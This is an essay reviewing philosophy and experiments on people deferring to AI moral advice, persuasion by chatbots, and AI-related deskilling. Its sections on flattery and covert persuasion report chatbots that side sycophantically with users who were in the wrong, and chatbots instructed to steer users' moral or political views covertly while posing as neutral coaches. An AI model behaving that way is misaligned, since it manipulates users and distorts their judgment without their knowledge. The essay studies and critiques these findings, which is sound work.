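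The philosopher Robert Howell, who wrote about "Google morals" years before ChatGPT, thinks that taking moral beliefs on trust damages character as a whole. A virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who accepts on trust that she should give money to the needy may feel no urge to give it, and the belief may be unconnected to her other beliefs. Hills replies that beliefs people reach on their own can be just as isolated, and that a true belief taken on trust may be a first step towards a more coherent outlook.

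### Finding a moral expert

People who are happy to defer on moral questions still have to find someone worth deferring to. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, just as there are facts about geography. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should feel no stranger than consulting a geographer. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that skepticism about moral expertise is therefore a formidable puzzle for realists, though she doesn't claim to have a definitive solution.

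This may be partly because moral experts are hard to identify. Anyone can check a weather forecast by looking out of the window the next day, but to check someone's answers to hard moral questions, people have to work out the answers themselves. As McGrath (2023) points out, they therefore tend to attribute good moral judgment to those who already agree with them.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people have no independent check on their own moral judgment either, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer their own judgment to a friend's. People also accept eyewitness reports, even though they can't assess a witness's eyesight without relying on their own senses. And nobody chooses a doctor by quizzing her on questions that doctors disagree about. Sliwa thinks people need only some reason to believe that an adviser is reliable on the matter at hand, such as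 having seen her judge similar matters well.

McGrath accepts that deferring is sometimes right and can give people moral knowledge, but she sees two drawbacks. People who defer can't give reasons when someone challenges their view, and they can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

### The case for deferring

Sliwa gives the example of an engaged couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer than the bride's and would be happy to pay, to contribute more towards the wedding. They ask a friend whose judgment they trust. The couple would save money if the answer were yes, while the friend has no financial stake in it. Friends may also be better at recognising a particular wrong. Sliwa compares this to reading X-rays, where a doctor who has seen many can tell a harmless blotch from a sign of disease. Thinking further after getting the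 advice may even make things worse, because the couple could talk themselves into the cheaper answer.

A pessimist could reply that the couple probably want to talk the matter over more than they want a ruling, as people who consult friends often do. But Cheng and colleagues found that people who ask a chatbot about right and wrong overwhelmingly ask for a ruling, so a defence of AI advice has to cover cases where people stop deliberating once they have the answer.

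Sliwa has other explanations for the cases that make deference look bad. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor makes a mistake when she decides on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, because thoughtful people disagree about it and another friend would have told her the opposite. The owner of a disputed Monet would make the same mistake by trusting one of the quarrelling experts. Susan always asks her mother about hard moral decisions so that she can blame her mother if things go wrong.

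Sliwa argues that asking for advice out of a wish to do right itself has moral worth. If a poor swimmer sees a child drowning and calls to a friend to jump in, it would be strange to worry about whether the poor swimmer gets full credit for the rescue. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad. Wanting to understand gives people a reason to keep thinking after they get an answer, but not a reason to refuse it.

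In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) goes further and argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer, because they ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong. In his main example, he tends to think his own country, Israel, is in the right whenever fighting breaks out, and is ashamed of this a few weeks later. His colleague Alon criticises each war from the start, and Enoch eventually agrees with him. Enoch argues that if he had to cast the deciding vote on funding the next war, he should vote as Alon advises, even if the war seemed justified to him at the time, because otherwise he would put other people at needless risk.

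An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a woman faces a series of moral choices, each with one right and one wrong option. She judges correctly 70% of the time and her adviser 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The adviser alone is right in 27% of cases (0.3 × 0.9), and she alone is right in 7% (0.7 × 0.1). When they disagree, the adviser is right about 79% of the time (27/34), so if she followed her own view in those cases, she would usually be wrong, and other people might suffer for it.

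Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy, and attributes this to the link between moral judgment and emotion. A good person responds to a child's fear or a friend's humiliation, while someone who defers may respond only to the thought that something or other is wrong.

### An urgent choice and a lifelong habit

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells her 19-year-old cousin that she is about to go out alone to meet a man she knows only from the internet. She has made her cousin promise to tell nobody. He takes promises seriously and can't decide whether this one still binds him. He asks an adviser he has good reason to trust, who tells him to ring the girl's parents at once, and he does.

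Enoch's argument fits this case closely. The cousin is unsure, the adviser probably sees the matter more clearly, and a mistake would harm the girl. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, defends a moderate pessimism about deference but agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless and that some decisions are too urgent for further thought. Hills would presumably say that the call lacked full moral worth, but her view allows that the cousin was right to make it. He could hardly justify leaving the girl at risk to make his own conduct more admirable.

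Knutzen thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to how people acquire moral beliefs and too little to how they keep them. Someone who learns from a friend where arctic foxes live can still rely on the friend's word 20 years later. But if the friend also told her that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong, and 20 years later she still has no other reason to believe it, something has gone wrong. The cousin, too, has time the next morning to think about why his promise was outweighed. If he works it out, he has lost very little by deferring.

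A lifelong habit of asking is harder to defend. Sliwa describes Maria, who has so little confidence in herself that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa finds this very troubling but doesn't blame moral testimony, because it would be just as bad if Maria let him decide what she wore and ate. In her view, Maria is no longer taking advice and has given up making decisions. A person who has a chatbot make all her decisions has given up the same thing.

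But people can also ask constantly without being timid. The cousin might instead be confident and busy, find that asking works, and take every moral question to the same adviser until he is 60. Each time, deferring makes him less likely to do wrong, and the practice he misses is too slight to matter. Enoch's duty to minimise risk applies when other things are equal, and over 40 years they may not be. Some decisions leave no time to ask, and he will have to make those with whatever judgment he has left.

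The argument from risk can therefore count against the habit of asking whenever possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the adviser is right 90% of the time, a man who regularly practises moral judgment is right 80% of the time, and one who never practises is right 60% of the time. Let s be the share of decisions he must make without help. If he asks whenever he can, and so never practises, his error rate is 0.1(1 − s) + 0.4s. If he never asks, it is 0.2. Asking whenever possible is better only if s is below one third. He could also form his own view first, then ask, and follow the adviser when they disagree. If that keeps him in practice, his error rate is 0.1(1 − s) + 0.2s.

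| Decisions he must make without help | Asks whenever he can | Never asks | Judges first, then asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% wrong | 20% wrong | 11% wrong |
| 30% | 19% wrong | 20% wrong | 13% wrong |
| 50% | 25% wrong | 20% wrong | 15% wrong |

So even someone who cares only about not wronging others has a reason to stay in practice. How strong that reason is depends on how much practice improves moral judgment, which is an empirical question. Judging first may also do less good than the table suggests, because people may put little effort into a judgment they expect to discard. As Knutzen acknowledges, moral reflection also takes time that people may need for more important things.

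Deferring without reconsidering also undermines the trust it depends on. Enoch can tell that Alon is reliable only because Enoch reconsiders each war for himself and comes to agree with him. If the cousin never reconsidered anything, he could not tell if his adviser had got worse.

### When the adviser is an AI

The engaged couple asked a friend because the friend had nothing to gain. A chatbot has no stake in who pays for the wedding either, but it receives only the couple's account and may tend to agree with them, so it is an imperfect way to correct their bias.

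Developers can test a chatbot on thousands of moral cases, which nobody could do with a friend. Good results on clear cases would be a reason to trust it on similar ones. On disputed cases, developers face the problem McGrath describes, because they must use their own moral views to decide which answers are right. Ordinary users are in a worse position. If people think that whoever agrees with them has good judgment, a sycophantic chatbot will seem wise to all its users, even when they disagree with one another. On a question like eating meat, a user who accepts one chatbot's verdict is no better off than Eleanor.

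A chatbot may also lack moral understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers to moral questions do not show that a model has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. Current chatbots at least appear to have all six of the abilities Hills lists, so her list doesn't settle whether they understand. Sliwa's later paper *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has suffered humiliation may understand what is wrong with it better than any explanation could convey. A chatbot has presumably never suffered it, so although Sliwa defends deference, an AI is more likely to fall short by her standard than by Hills's.

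None of this would matter much to the cousin on the night itself. He needs only an advisor that is reliable on questions like his, just as people rightly trust a thermometer that understands nothing about heat. The advisor's understanding matters more to someone who hopes to learn from it, because a model could reach the right verdict but give a bad reason, which the user might then apply to other cases.

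Chatbots usually give reasons, which weakens the pessimists' case because it is strongest against bare verdicts. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, argue that testimony can pass on moral reasons and that people can then act for those reasons. The cousin might learn that the girl's safety matters more than her secret, and ring her parents for that reason. Some explanations are simple enough for anyone to understand at once, but others only give the user something to repeat. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points out that a person can explain why something is so without seeing how it bears on what to do. Users may also pay little attention to the reasons, since Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that AI advice with good reasons was no more persuasive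 than advice with none.

Human advisers can also answer for what they say. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* describes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's view that people with moral authority show wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness, and can "stand behind their words". If a friend had told the cousin to break his promise, and the man had turned out to be harmless, the friend could have gone with the cousin to admit the mistake to the girl. A chatbot can write an apology, but it has no friendship to lose. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but will probably never hear about one broken promise.

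This means that only the cousin can answer to the girl. If all he can tell her is that a chatbot advised it, she has no judgment of his to argue with. But the advice is no less likely to be right, so this doesn't defeat Enoch's argument.

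## Does AI advice change moral judgments, and does the change last?

The arguments about deskilling and homogenization both depend on AI advice changing people's moral judgments. Researchers ran an early test with ChatGPT on 21 December 2022, three weeks after its release. Later experiments have found effects ranging from very large to almost zero.

### Rulings from an inconsistent chatbot

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT in several different wordings whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed its answers to US residents who each judged one of two trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person.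 In the bridge version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the stranger.

Each participant read one question and answer, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". In the bridge version, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. With the "moral advisor" label, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also shifted judgments in the switch version. The label made no statistically significant difference in either version.

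Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. For the two ChatGPT groups in the bridge version, that may be about right. Random assignment should have made these groups alike, so without advice about the same share of each would have approved of pushing. One kind of advice presumably raised that share to 63% and the other lowered it to 25%. Whatever the starting share was between those figures, the two changes add up to 38 points, or an average of 19 points per group. If nobody reacted against the advice, about 81% of the people in these groups really would have made the same judgment without it.

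Krügel and colleagues have better evidence that people underestimated the influence of the advice. They asked participants what they would have decided on their own, and the answers still differed depending on which advice participants had read. If participants had been able to discount the effect of the advice, their answers should not have differed in this way. Participants were less confident about others than about themselves, and only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

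The experiment had no group that judged without advice, and no participants chatted with the AI. The researchers kept only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the rest could not correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Participants who read less attentively were probably less affected by the advice. ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on this well-known problem, so the study is now better evidence of how people respond to advice than of what chatbots advise.

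*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up study from May 2023 that tested whether the arguments had persuaded people. The researchers used the bridge version again but removed the argument from half of the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. This time, 1,269 people passed the comprehension questions.

| Adviser named | Form of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to push |
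|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Bare recommendation | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | With an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | Bare recommendation | 78% | 19% |

Adding arguments to the advice made no detectable difference. This looks like nearly pure moral deference, since people who read a bare recommendation were given no reasons to adopt. Krügel and colleagues think people accept any advice as an easy way out of a painful choice and justify it to themselves later. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority but found the same advice more plausible. The researchers take this as a sign of rationalization. However, people who follow an adviser they don't look up to may be the ones who found its advice convincing to begin with.

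The reasons in this dilemma are also obvious. Anyone told that it is right to sacrifice one person to save five can work out why, so stating the reasons may add nothing. Reasons might matter more in advice about a quarrel between relatives, although Landes, Francis and Everett also found that good reasons did not make AI moral advice more persuasive.

### When reasons did make a difference

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, got a different result in Moscow. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer before the real participant answered. Their 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas. A control group judged them alone. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, four of whom answered before them. The rest first heard answers from a supposed AI, either bare or with a sentence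 or two of ethical reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers contradicted what most people consider right.

Participants moved about as far towards an AI that gave reasons as towards a human majority, and clearly less towards an AI that gave none. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the ones participants wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% in the group with the reasoning AI. People seem to have gone along with the human majority to avoid standing out, while those who moved towards the reasoning AI mostly kept the same answer in private.

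Repetition may explain the conflict with the trolley studies. People may give one surprising recommendation the benefit of the doubt, but begin to think the machine is broken when it gives a dozen strange answers without explanation. Several participants who heard only the answers told interviewers that the AI must be undertrained, and one called it "a soulless machine". The evidence is weak, though, because the "AI" was a set of recordings in a robotic voice, each group had only about 40 people, and there was no follow-up. The description of the conformity score also doesn't make clear how the researchers used the control group's answers to decide which answers counted as conformist.

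In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem before hearing from the AI. Each participant then watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and judged again. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version.

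Older adults reversed their judgments more often than younger adults (39% versus 23% on the switch dilemma and 41% versus 32% on the bridge dilemma), but the overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Among older adults, those with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change their minds about the bridge. People also reversed more often when they had found the judgment difficult and, on the switch, when they had been less confident. Trust in AI and previous use of chatbots did not predict reversals.

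Tamura and colleagues compare these figures with research suggesting that people usually give others' advice only 20% to 30% of the weight in their decisions, which is close to the weight in the simple model of shared advice. But a 30% weight on advice doesn't mean that 30% of people switch sides, since a small shift can carry someone across the midpoint. Everyone in the study also received a counterargument, so some people might have changed their answers only because an experimenter asked them to reconsider, and a human counterargument might have worked just as well.

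### Chatbots with a moral theory

Reading a transcript or watching a video is a poor substitute for a conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people talk to chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One chatbot argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their outcomes.

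In the first study, participants judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same 20 with one of the chatbots, judging each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Of the 160 people who started, 124 remained in the final sample, and they averaged 49 exchanges each.

Lyu and colleagues measured moral outlook with process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013. Someone who refuses to push one stranger to save five others may feel strongly that killing is wrong or may care little about saving the five, and a single dilemma can't distinguish between these reasons. The method therefore uses two sets of ten cases. In the conflict cases, a harmful act would bring a greater benefit, so duty favors refusing and the outcome favors acting. In the other set, a similar act would bring too little benefit to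 justify the harm, so both favor refusing.

I is the share of conflict cases in which a person rejects the harmful act, and C is the share of the other cases in which she rejects it. Her outcome score, U = C − I, measures how much more willing she is to accept harm when it leads to a better outcome. Her duty score, D = I / (1 − U), estimates how often she rejects harm when she has not already decided based on outcomes.

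Suppose Anna and Ben each reject harm in four of the ten conflict cases. Anna also rejects it in nine of the other ten, which gives her an outcome score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a duty score of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Ben rejects it in only five of the other ten, so he scores 0.1 for outcomes and about 0.44 for duty. They reject harm equally often in the conflict cases, but Anna is more sensitive to both outcomes and duty. The published scores use a different scale, where 0 is the average for the whole study.

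| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Outcome | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Duty | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory and did not significantly change the other. After two weeks, the duty-based group had kept about 72% of its gain and the outcome-based group about 81%.

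Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalized the chatbots' arguments, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so people may have remembered their earlier answers. Someone could decide after a discussion that a particular killing was wrong and repeat that answer two weeks later without judging anything else differently. Testing participants on new dilemmas would have settled which explanation was right. The first study also had no group without AI, so we can't tell how far answers would have drifted on their own, although drift would not explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

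A second study, with 274 Americans and no follow-up, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Duty scores averaged 0.45 among people who talked to the duty-based chatbot and −0.18 among those without AI. Outcome scores averaged 0.62 among people who talked to the outcome-based chatbot and 0.01 among those without AI. This time the duty-based chatbot also lowered outcome scores, to −0.59.

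Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, none of which the chatbots had discussed. Participants with higher duty scores were more opposed to nearly all of them, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of duty see supporting a new policy as riskier than leaving things alone. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect of this kind, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what those consequences will be.

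These policy effects are indirect. The researchers estimated how much the chatbot raised duty scores, then how strongly duty scores were linked to policy views, and multiplied the two. The largest effect on agreement was a 0.52-point drop for abortion rights, on a seven-point scale. Random assignment supports only the estimate of the chatbot's effect on duty scores. The link between those scores and policy views is a correlation, and religion, for example, could make someone both more duty-minded and more opposed to abortion. The chatbot could also push opinion the other way by another route, so an indirect effect can appear even when the chatbot and control groups hold the same policy views on average.

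### Persuasion through questions

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot that gave no verdicts. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 participants rated how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot secretly tried to change the participant's rating, while for the other four, a different chatbot made small talk about topics such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

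The researchers instructed the persuading chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach. It asked for the reasons behind the rating, offered comparisons and ended each turn with a question. If someone had rated the act above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the offender or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm and the duties of the offender's role. It never told participants which way it was trying to move their ratings.

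Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Low ratings, which only 26 people had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over time, but neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant.

This chatbot would look to users much like a Socratic assistant, yet it could steer them by choosing what to ask about. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that made small talk, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants did not notice its purpose. This evidence is indirect, since people can suspect a motive and still like the conversation.

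The main weakness is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift anyway. Someone who impulsively chooses 8 will probably choose something lower next time, a pattern called regression to the mean. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at high and low ratings of acts that participants had not discussed. Those ratings barely moved over the first few minutes, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks the high ratings among them fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady. Part of the apparent lasting effect may therefore be drift that would have happened without the chatbot.

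Thinking about any act for five minutes might also make people's ratings of it less extreme, and a comparison with conversations about pets can't rule that out. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without favouring either side. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought offenders deserved, so a changed moral rating may not change how someone would treat the offender.

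### Flattery and apology

The chatbots in these experiments often persuaded people away from their first view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot pushes them further into it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where other users had blamed the writer, yet the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The set included no writers whom the forum had cleared, so it could not show whether the models also wrongly blamed such people.

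Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by asking whether participants felt they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

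People who received flattering replies felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1 point in their own. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 points in their own. The smaller effects are more relevant because these people had been through the dispute and would have to apologize themselves.

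Even that figure does not show how much harm flattery does. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They included no even-handed chatbot and no group without AI, so the gap of 0.49 could come from flattery, from criticism that made people more willing to apologize, or from both. They also asked about intentions immediately afterwards and did not track whether anyone apologized.

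One possible explanation for the effect, from an exploratory analysis, is that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. Someone who asks about a quarrel with her brother may therefore give less thought to his side, and noticing his side is part of moral skill. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as objective, about as often as others said this of the critical one.

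### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion over eight weeks rather than only in a single session. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

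Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

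Other research leaves little doubt that AI can persuade people who are paying attention. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers across nearly 19,000 conversations, largely because it could supply more information faster. It was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of such persuasive power outside studies.

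The eight-week experiment tested covert and open persuasion on the same kind of opinion, so unusually firm views on economic policy can't explain the gap between 1 and 21 points. How firmly people hold their views could still partly explain why trolley judgments, which few people have had reason to think about, moved so much. Tamura and colleagues' finding about confidence and difficulty is consistent with this.

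Attention probably explains much of the gap. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use the political scientist John Zaller's idea that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Someone who seldom talks to a chatbot about economic policy receives very little of its argument. If 9% of the covert group had had a conversation as effective as the open one and the rest had been unaffected, the average effect would have been 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Many weak remarks to everyone could also produce that average, in which case attention would explain less of the gap.

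Secrecy alone seems a less likely explanation, because Teng and colleagues' chatbot also hid its purpose and still changed people's views. But that chatbot had five minutes to discuss its subject. A chatbot that has to wait for its subject to come up, and then stay inconspicuous, is at a much greater disadvantage.

Most of the moral experiments also used advisers that researchers had told to take a side or had chosen because they already did. In the 2025 study *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, models instructed to argue for a political position clearly moved people's answers towards it, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. An everyday chatbot with a mild moral leaning may therefore influence people much less than Lyu and colleagues' chatbots did.

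Conversation may add to the effect because people argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they doubted it could change its mind, and they were persuaded more. This could also explain why the label made so little difference in the trolley studies, where participants could not argue back.

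Few of these experiments tested whether the change lasts. The best evidence outside morality is from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation on British political opinions remained a month later. Most of the effect had faded, but more remained than one might expect from a five-minute chat.

The reassuring result from the covert experiment applies only partly to moral advice. People who ask a chatbot whether they were wrong have chosen the topic and are waiting for an answer, so they are more like the participants in the open conversation. A woman who asks whether she was unfair to her sister will probably pay attention to the answer, and it may well change what she does next. But her general views about what families owe one another may come up only in passing, as economic policy did for the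 covert group, and would have to shift through many small nudges.

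## Does using AI weaken the skills it replaces?

Experiments on persuasion can't show whether AI advice causes deskilling, because someone can adopt a chatbot's opinion about forgiveness and still be able to think about forgiveness without it. To test for deskilling, researchers have to take the AI away and see how well people perform. The best studies of this kind concern medicine, school subjects and programming.

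Discussions of this research often confuse three effects. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI performs worse while using the AI. A student who lets an AI do his exercises may learn less than he would have on his own. A doctor who can no longer find a tumour that she could once find unaided has lost a skill. Only the third effect is deskilling in the strict sense, but moral deskilling as defined earlier also includes skills that people never acquire, so the evidence on learning matters too.

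*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates the quality of what a person produces with AI, Y, from the change in her own ability, ΔK = K₁ − K₀. K₀ is how well she does without AI at the start, and K₁ is how well she does without it after a period of use. Suppose two students each score 50 on a test in September. One does his homework with AI and gets 90 for it, but scores 55 on the December exam without it. The other works alone and scores 65 on the exam. ΔK is 5 for the AI user and 15 for his classmate, so the AI user learned less but did not lose skill, which would have required a December score below 50.

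### Mistakes made while using AI

People often do better work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on doctors. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But in other experiments, people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Bad advice from a language model also misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

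These errors can do serious harm, but they don't show that anyone has lost a skill. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI might still read the same scan correctly without it. People also don't always defer to AI. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Many of the doctors with access evidently didn't adopt its better answers.

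*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two widely cited surveys from 2025. Lee and colleagues found that knowledge workers reported less cognitive effort when they used generative AI, and Gerlich found that frequent AI users tended to offload more of their thinking and had weaker critical thinking. Neither result shows that AI weakened anyone's abilities. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. People can also put less effort into a task without becoming worse at it, as most do when they drive a familiar route. The surveys also rely on self-reports, and the donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues were poor judges of how they used AI.

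### Learning less

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest trials of learning with AI, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, another with a version that used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a control group with only textbooks and notes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades.

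Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and then 17% worse in an exam without AI. Those with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice, and their exam results showed no detectable deficit. This suggests the hints prevented most of the harm, though a small deficit could have gone undetected. The result is still modest, because students who did that much better in practice should have had some advantage in the exam if they had learned from it.

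Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 working programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. In a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

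The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
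| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have picked better methods. Still, the two people who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it started the same way as those who only delegated, but scored more than twice as high. Moral advice may work similarly, since a user who asks for a ruling may or may not then ask for the reasons.

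Other trials that Fan reviews had mixed results. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. In a trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

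Fan distinguishes the help researchers assign from the thinking people do. One person may click through hints without reading them, while another checks a ready-made answer line by line. The trials randomly assigned access or types of help, but none could assign how hard people thought. The explanation that AI harms learning when it takes over the thinking is therefore well supported but not established.

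### Giving up sooner

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* concerns a skill the participants were just starting to learn. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested skills most adults already have in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In three trials with 1,222 Americans, they gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar for a series of problems, removed it without warning, and then gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

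| Task | People analysed | Correct without AI (AI group, control group) | Skipped without AI (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened both groups using a pretest without AI, and the gap was 6 points. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in that experiment, though it was in the other two.

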